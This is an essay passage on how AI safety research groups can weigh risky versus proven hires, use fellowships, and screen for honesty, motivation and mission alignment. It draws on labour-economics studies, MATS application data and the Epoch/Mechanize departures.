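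Suppose an experienced researcher is known to produce 110 a year. An employer that expects to gain from a newcomer only in the first year compares that 110 with the newcomer's expected 100 and hires the experienced researcher. But over four years, the field would get 475 by trying the newcomer and switching to someone like the experienced researcher if the newcomer turned out to be worse, compared with 440 from hiring the experienced researcher from the start. The newcomer could offer to work for less at first, but Terviö assumes that workers can't afford to pay for their own trial.

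*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Tervio, 2022) looks for this pattern in four decades of performance records from a single labor market. It reports that more than a fifth of the experienced people whom firms hired had already shown less ability than the average recent novice. On this theory, even an experienced worker who matches that average is a poor choice, because the novice might turn out to be much better. By a stricter standard that takes this into account, around 40% of the experienced hires were mediocre. The theory seems likely to apply to research too, since rival employers can see from published papers who is good.

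### Do employers pay for upside?

Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, tested Lazear's predictions on baseball players other than pitchers from 1987 to 1993. Early in their careers, players could negotiate only with their own team, which gave the team the advantage that Lazear's argument requires. In 934 observations of these early-career players, those whose records varied more from season to season earned more the following year than others with similar average performance. Players one standard deviation higher in this variance earned 7% more, or 8.6% more if they had never changed teams.

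Among players who could negotiate with any team, the premium was smaller and not statistically significant. Bollinger and Hotchkiss conclude that a team will pay for risk only if it has some power over its players. But the difference between the two groups' estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that the study measured the right kind of risk. A team may already fully understand how erratic a player is, and then it has nothing to learn by keeping him. The premium was zero or negative in players' first two seasons, when teams should have had the most to learn, and it grew after that. Bollinger and Hotchkiss reply that teams need a few seasons to measure a player's variance, and that players who last longer can expect longer careers. Both points are reasonable, but the pattern fits Lazear's argument less well than the 7%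 figure suggests.

In the football draft, teams know less about players from small colleges, which could work against those players or in their favor. *Uncertainty, Hiring, and Subsequent Performance* (Hendricks, DeBrock and Koenker, 2003) compared teams' choices with players' later success and found signs of both effects. LaFiandra (2020), in *Valuation Problems in the Presence of Imperfect Information*, reports that the 2003 study found teams more willing to gamble on these players near the end of the draft.

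*Evaluating National Football League Draft Choices* (Boulier, Stekler and colleagues, 2009) estimates that only 24% of quarterbacks and 19% of wide receivers picked 61st or later in the drafts of 1974 to 2005 played for at least five years. A team that expects most of its late picks to fail loses little by taking the less predictable player. This evidence shows that teams act as if they value upside, but not that they value it correctly. Their overconfidence about early picks is a reason to doubt that they do.

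Employers of business graduates seem to take more risks on candidates when the job has a fixed end date. In *Exploration for Human Capital*, Kuhnen and Oyer (2016) studied 30,783 applications by students at one American business school between 2007 and 2009. Candidates who had worked in the firm's industry had 1.66 times the odds of getting a summer internship offer as those who hadn't, but 2.38 times the odds of getting a full-time offer. Firms then offered full-time jobs to 63% of the interns with industry experience and 40% of the others, so they did use the internships to screen people out.

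Part of the difference between 1.66 and 2.38 may have other causes. The students applying for full-time jobs included most of those whose summer employer hadn't yet offered to take them back, and firms may have suspected that these students had done badly. Kuhnen and Oyer also acknowledge that industry experience is a skill, and employers may have valued it for that reason.

### Learning about a type of candidate

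An employer that tries someone with an unusual background also learns a little about similar candidates. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats hiring as a version of a gambler's choice between a slot machine that has paid well so far and one that has barely been tried. The study used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés.

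Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, equal to 1.96 times the standard error of the prediction. If a familiar kind of applicant had a predicted chance of 30% with a standard error of 2 points, and an unusual one had 22% with a standard error of 8 points, the second algorithm would score them at about 34% and 38% and pick the unusual one first.

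| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after an interview | Interviews per hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 10 | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 32% | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 27% | 3.7 | 24.3% |

Recruiters had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated how these people would have done from similar applicants who did get interviews, rather than running an experiment. The outcome was whether the company hired someone, which is weak evidence of how well that person went on to work. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the data used to build the algorithms, only 296 had performance ratings.

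Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters, but exploration can't be the reason, because the algorithm without the bonus did best. Exploration required about 0.6 extra interviews per hire, and neither algorithm visibly learned anything over the 16 months of the test. The bonus led to faster learning only in simulations, such as one in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired all of them. The study shows that exploration at the résumé stage can bring in people whom an ordinary algorithm would overlook, with few extra interviews. We don't yet know whether it leads to better hires later.

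A small research group would learn very slowly from one or two unusual hires a year. Interviews would be a less expensive way to explore. The group could reserve five of its thirty interview places for people with backgrounds it has rarely tried, and record how they do.

### When the risk isn't worth taking

All of these gains depend on dismissing people, which supervisors often avoid, as Schmidt and Hunter noted about tryouts. In the first example, a manager who replaces only half of the poor performers gets an expected total of 430, and one who never replaces anyone gets 400, the same as with a safe hire. Reluctance to dismiss does more harm when the risky candidate is worse on average. With a candidate who would produce 50 or 130, the employer has to replace more than 53% of the poor performers to match the safe hire. A director who has never dismissed anyone should probably assume they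 won't dismiss a risky hire either.

Mentoring can also use up most of the gain. Suppose a senior researcher who produces 200 a year would spend a quarter of a year training a risky hire, but only a tenth of a year training a safe one. Training the risky hire reduces the senior researcher's output by 50. Half of the time, a replacement must then be trained, which reduces it by another 20, so the average loss is 60. The loss with a safe hire is 20. The difference of 40 reduces the risky hire's advantage from 60 to 20. A group with one good mentor may also be unable to support two risky hires at once, however promising they are.

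Dismissal also harms the person dismissed. If pay is 100 a year and finding other work takes five months, they lose about 42 in pay. Since half of the risky hires lose their jobs, the average cost per risky hire is 21, about a third of the employer's gain. Severance moves this cost to the employer without reducing it, and money may not make up for a lost visa or a family's move to another city. Candidates can weigh these risks only if the employer tells them the odds of dismissal before they resign from their current job.

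The argument fails if a bad hire can do damage that dismissal doesn't undo. A researcher might invent data that colleagues rely on for years, or leak confidential material. Suppose the risky hire is 2 percentage points more likely than the safe one to cause such damage in the first year. If the damage amounts to 3,000, or thirty years of a safe hire's output, the expected loss cancels the risky hire's advantage of 60. One serious leak could easily do that much damage to a small organization. An employer can take a chance on someone's ability by starting them on work that is easy to check and gives them no access to anything sensitive. For a post that requires such access from the first day, the employer should prefer the candidate it knows well.

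### Fixed-term fellowships

A fellowship ends on a set date, so the employer doesn't have to dismiss a candidate it doesn't want to keep, but it has less time to judge. Suppose the risky candidate in the first example starts with a three-month fellowship, after which the employer judges correctly three quarters of the time and fills the post for the rest of the four years. The expected total is about 438. A permanent job in which the employer is certain after a year gives 460 before dismissal costs, so the fellowship is better if each dismissal costs more than about 45, or five months of a safe hire's output. If the judgment after three months is right only 60% of the time, the fellowship gives 415, still slightly better than a safe hire.

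The employer benefits only if it is willing to turn some fellows away. MATS extends funding for more than 80% of the fellows who apply. This may mean that its admissions are accurate, or that mentors find it hard to say no. If half of the applicants for extensions had turned out to be poor researchers, an 80% rate would mean that at least 60% of the poor ones continued. (Weak fellows may not apply, in which case the rate is less worrying.)

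Fellows usually publish what they find, so rivals can see who is good and the host may lose its best people. A company might therefore decide that its fellowship isn't worth the cost. A charity that wants the whole field to make progress still gains when a fellow it discovered does excellent work elsewhere, and if Terviö is right, employers left to themselves will pay for too few such trials. So the charity should be more willing than most employers to offer a fellowship to a self-taught applicant who has done one excellent research task, even over someone with a long record of decent work. For a permanent post that would be hard to end, the candidate with the long record may be the better choice.

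## Can employers screen for honesty, motivation and commitment to the mission?

An employer that hires an unfamiliar candidate risks misjudging their character as well as their ability. Recruiters often call this "fit" or "alignment", but those words cover three different things: whether someone will avoid doing harm at work, wants to do the work, and shares the organization's aims. A researcher may worry constantly about the risks from AI and still hide a result that weakens their case, while another may be scrupulously honest and love running experiments but think those risks are overblown.

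### Tests of honesty

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether applicants have ever stolen from an employer and how severely a company should punish theft. Personality-based tests instead contain questions about traits such as dependability and self-control, which disguises their purpose. US federal law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors since 1988, so questionnaires are the main alternative.

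Two large reviews differ on how well integrity tests work. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards. The table uses figures reported by Sackett and colleagues to compare the two reviews' results for studies that tested applicants and later measured their job performance. Each review had about 7,000 people in such studies.

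| | 1993 review | 2012 review |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of applicants | 23 | 24 |
| Average observed correlation | .25 | .11 |
| Corrected for noise in the performance measure | .35 | .15 |
| Also corrected for range restriction | .41 | .18 |

Much of the dispute is about data from the companies that sell the tests. A review by Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity of .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by others. Publishers may release only their favorable results, but they may also run different kinds of studies, so the gap doesn't prove bias. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and colleagues replied for the publishers and attributed the review's cautious conclusions to its limited scope. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge's team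 answered that only about 30% of the 1993 studies it could obtain met its standards.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to explain why the reviews differed but couldn't. Sackett's team later recalculated the 1993 figure as .44 and averaged it with .18, so the .31 in its 2022 ranking is a compromise between two incompatible estimates. At .44, the higher scorer of two random applicants performs better 64% of the time, compared with only 56% at .18. An employer considering a test should probably expect a validity nearer the lower figure, because test sellers supplied much of the evidence for the higher one.

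Integrity tests predict misconduct better than they predict performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report a corrected correlation of .32 between test scores and counterproductive behavior, such as theft or skipping work. The correlation is .42 when people report their own misconduct, .15 when the data come from the employer's records, and .11 when other people report it. Someone who admits to theft on a test will probably admit to it in a survey too, which inflates the .42. Misconduct that nobody noticed won't be in the records, so the .15 may be too low.

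Even with a validity of .32, a test finds few of the people an employer most wants to avoid, because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants would do serious damage if hired, and the employer rejects the 100 worst scorers. If scores and the tendency to do damage both follow a bell curve, the employer will reject about six of the 20, along with 94 people who would not have done serious damage. With a validity of .15, the employer will reject three or four of the 20.

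Integrity tests predict disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone, according to *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a report version of the 1993 review. In research, the equivalent of theft might be inventing data or leaving out a failed experiment. A test that mostly detects unreliable workers may not detect a diligent researcher who fabricates results.

### What faking does to a ranking

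Applicants can usually guess which answers an employer wants. Exaggerated answers can change how applicants rank only if some people exaggerate more than others.

Suppose 240 people apply for twelve places, and 48 of them exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation. If the group hires the twelve top scorers, it should expect seven or eight of them to be exaggerators, although only a fifth of the applicants exaggerated. The honest scores of these twelve would average 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for the twelve who would have been hired if everyone had answered honestly. Exaggeration therefore changes who gets the jobs much more than it lowers the average quality of those hired, as long as exaggerators are no worse than others with the same honest score.

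That condition is doubtful for a test of honesty, since the people who lie on it may be the ones it is supposed to catch. Using the test only to reject the lowest-scoring tenth doesn't solve the problem. The group would turn away fewer than one of the 48 exaggerators on average, compared with about five if all 48 had answered honestly.

The tests are still of some use when applicants fake their answers. The studies in the table tested real applicants, who had a strong incentive to fake, and both reviews still found positive correlations. Studies of current staff are a less reliable guide, and the 1993 review found signs that they overstate how well the tests predict misconduct.

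### Wanting to do the work

Questionnaires about motivation predict performance modestly. Sackett's team estimates a validity of .24 for how well a person's interests match the job. For conscientiousness it estimates .19, or .25 when the questions ask how people behave at work instead of in general.

An employer can also influence who applies. When Zambia's government created a new post for rural health workers, it worried that offering a career would attract people who cared less about their communities. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this by randomly assigning 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One emphasized promotion to jobs such as nurse, and the other emphasized serving the community. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences between the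 two groups should mostly reflect who had applied and been chosen.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, average applicant | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Concern for the community, average applicant | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score, people chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Concern for the community, people chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Household visits per worker in 18 months | 413 | 319 |

The applicants who responded to the career poster were more able and seemed to care slightly less about the community, though chance could easily explain the second difference. Among the people the local panels chose, both groups cared about the community equally. Workers recruited with the career poster made 29% more visits and were no more likely to quit, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25% lower.

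Ashraf and colleagues explain this by arguing that able people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modestly paid public job must care about it. On this argument, an employer that chooses the most able applicants will also get motivated ones. The evidence on motivation is thin, because it came from applicants' own statements about staying in the community and their responses to a picture of overlapping circles labeled "self" and "community". The differences that the researchers could measure explained only 44% of the gap in visits.

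An experiment in Uganda found the opposite effect. The charity BRAC was recruiting part-time health promoters, who visit households and earn money by selling health products. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the advertised earnings. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), and others that they would earn at least 7,000. The higher figure attracted 36% more applicants but put off women who had volunteered in health care. It also made the job look more like a business and less like a service. Women recruited with the higher figure did fewer checks on mothers and babies, and after two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

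Some of them may have quit out of disappointment, since 200,000 shillings was the top of the range. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the 14 points to a bad surprise about pay. If they are right, the Ugandan result is partly a reason not to oversell a job.

The two programs also differed in how much choice they had. Zambia's panels interviewed 4.7 people for each post and gave the most weight to skills, while BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy. An employer with few applicants has to hire someone close to the average applicant, so an advertisement that changes the average matters more. A research group with 240 applicants for twelve places is more like the Zambian government, and it probably doesn't need to hide good career prospects to keep out the unmotivated.

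Applying for a job is evidence of motivation when the job pays much less than the applicant could earn elsewhere. A machine learning engineer who could earn $400,000 gives such evidence by applying for a nonprofit job at $150,000, but not by applying to a company that pays $400,000.

### Sharing the mission

AI safety employers have unusual reasons to care about their staff's aims. Someone who learns to train and test language models for safety research can use the same skills to make more capable systems. Staff may also have access to unreleased models or methods for bypassing safeguards, and one harmful hire with that access can cancel the gains from many good ones.

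These worries became public in April 2025, when Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, to found Mechanize. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces for training AI agents, with the aim of automating all work. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported the backlash against Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022.

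Critics in the effective altruism movement said the three had built their expertise with money meant to make AI safer and were now using that expertise to speed AI up. Epoch had received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Some critics also asked whether Mechanize would benefit from Epoch's benchmarks, though at least one admitted not knowing which results the company was using.

Defenders replied that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time and believed automation would make people much richer. They also questioned whether Epoch had ever been a safety organization, since it produced data and forecasts for people of any view. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, said that learning more about AI had led to more skepticism about the risks, and that its staff held a range of opinions. One employee warned that relying only on committed safety advocates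 for forecasts would create an intellectual bubble.

An honesty test would have been irrelevant here, because the founders' views were no secret. A mission screen might have kept them out, but it could also have made Epoch's forecasts worse by removing people who disagreed. Sevilla's change of mind also shows that a screen at hiring can't detect opinions people form later. The critics have a stronger case about the unstated understanding between Epoch and its funders. A funder that objects to commercial use of unpublished data or benchmarks can put that in the grant agreement, although no agreement can make people forget what they have learned.

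Commitment to a mission is also different from loyalty to an employer. People who care strongly about an organization's aims may be the first to leave if they think it has abandoned those aims. CNN (2026) reported that a safety researcher named Sharma had left Anthropic after writing of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", though Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving.

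### Scoring applicants' views on AI risk

MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 cohort to rank a list of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that research streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The score predicted which applicants were ranked with an AUC of .65 among all applicants and .61 among those who reached the last stage of the empirical track.

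The two figures don't really support MATS's conclusion that the score is mostly useful before the last stage, because their confidence intervals overlap widely and both correspond to a correlation of about .15 by Salgado's conversion. The score predicted better than the number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed, which had an AUC of .53, barely above chance.

Like the results for the composite score, these results concern only whom mentors chose. MATS couldn't yet test whether people who agreed with the reference ranking did better research or stayed in the field. In its overall summary, MATS recommends keeping the score but not relying on it uncritically.

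The score may also measure familiarity with the field's usual opinions. Suppose a form asks applicants to order five risks and converts the rank correlation with the reference order into a score from 0 to 100. Someone who copies the order from the organization's website gets 100, while someone who swaps the first and third risks gets 80, whether they have a careful argument for the change or guessed. Once applicants know the question counts, coaching will be easy, and a language model could probably supply the expected answer. It would be better to ask applicants to defend their ranking and name evidence that would change it, then grade the reasoning and ignore the order.

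### What a mission screen costs

Any extra requirement leaves fewer people to choose from. Suppose a mission screen unrelated to research ability rejects half of the 240 applicants, and the group picks its twelve hires from the rest with a structured interview (validity .42). If performance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% of the mean, the screen reduces the twelve hires' combined output by about three quarters of an average researcher's output. If performance is lognormal with s = 1, the reduction is about three average researchers' output.

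Suppose that a tenth of hires would otherwise leave to build more capable AI, and that the screen correlates .20 with this tendency. The share who leave falls from 10% to about 7%, or one fewer departure for every 36 people hired. For each departure avoided, the employer gives up the output of more than two average researchers under the bell curve and about nine under the lognormal. Rejecting only the tenth who score lowest on the screen roughly halves the output lost per departure avoided, but prevents far fewer departures. A strict screen with this accuracy makes sense only where one departure would do great harm.

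Mission screens can also favor insiders. MATS found that references from AI safety organizations were the most useful kind for predicting which applicants streams would rank. Fellows with such a referee also received slightly better mentor evaluations, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares only 32 of them with 54 others, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning scored .49 lower than the rest. Because mentors also rate mission alignment, people who already belong to the field may have an advantage that has little to do with their research.

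The law also sets limits. Britain's Equality Act protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and in 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief about man-made climate change could qualify. A deeply held view about AI might too. US federal law forbids most employers to discriminate by religion, and California also protects employees' political activities. Employers are safer asking whether candidates will do what the job requires, such as keeping results confidential, than asking what they believe.

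### References, past choices and staged access

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This puts candidates without connections at a serious disadvantage. The interviews also don't show that trusted references predict honesty or commitment.

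References would be fairer and probably more informative if employers asked every candidate's referees the same questions about conduct. They could ask a former supervisor whether the candidate had ever reported a result that counted against their own idea, and how they behaved when a project became dull. Someone who watched the candidate for months can answer from memory, while candidates can easily polish their own answers on a questionnaire.

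Past choices are harder to fake than opinions. MATS suggests replacing its list of AI safety activities with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. Turning down a better-paid job or finishing a tedious replication is stronger evidence of motivation than a statement of concern. But not everyone can afford unpaid work or a lower salary, so employers should judge what applicants did in light of the opportunities they had. A newcomer who spent ten evenings checking a published result may be as committed as someone with three fellowships.

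To prevent harm, an employer can rely less on predicting how people will behave and more on controlling access. A new researcher could start on public models and data, with a colleague rerunning their main results, and get access to confidential systems after six months of reliable work. This protects the employer even if it has misjudged someone, and it applies equally to insiders with glowing references. A patient wrongdoer could wait six months, so the most sensitive systems need logging and a second person's approval however long someone has worked there. Staged access also can't stop a researcher from leaving with valuable skills. California generally doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so employers there have to accept that some people they train will leave to do work the employer disagrees with.
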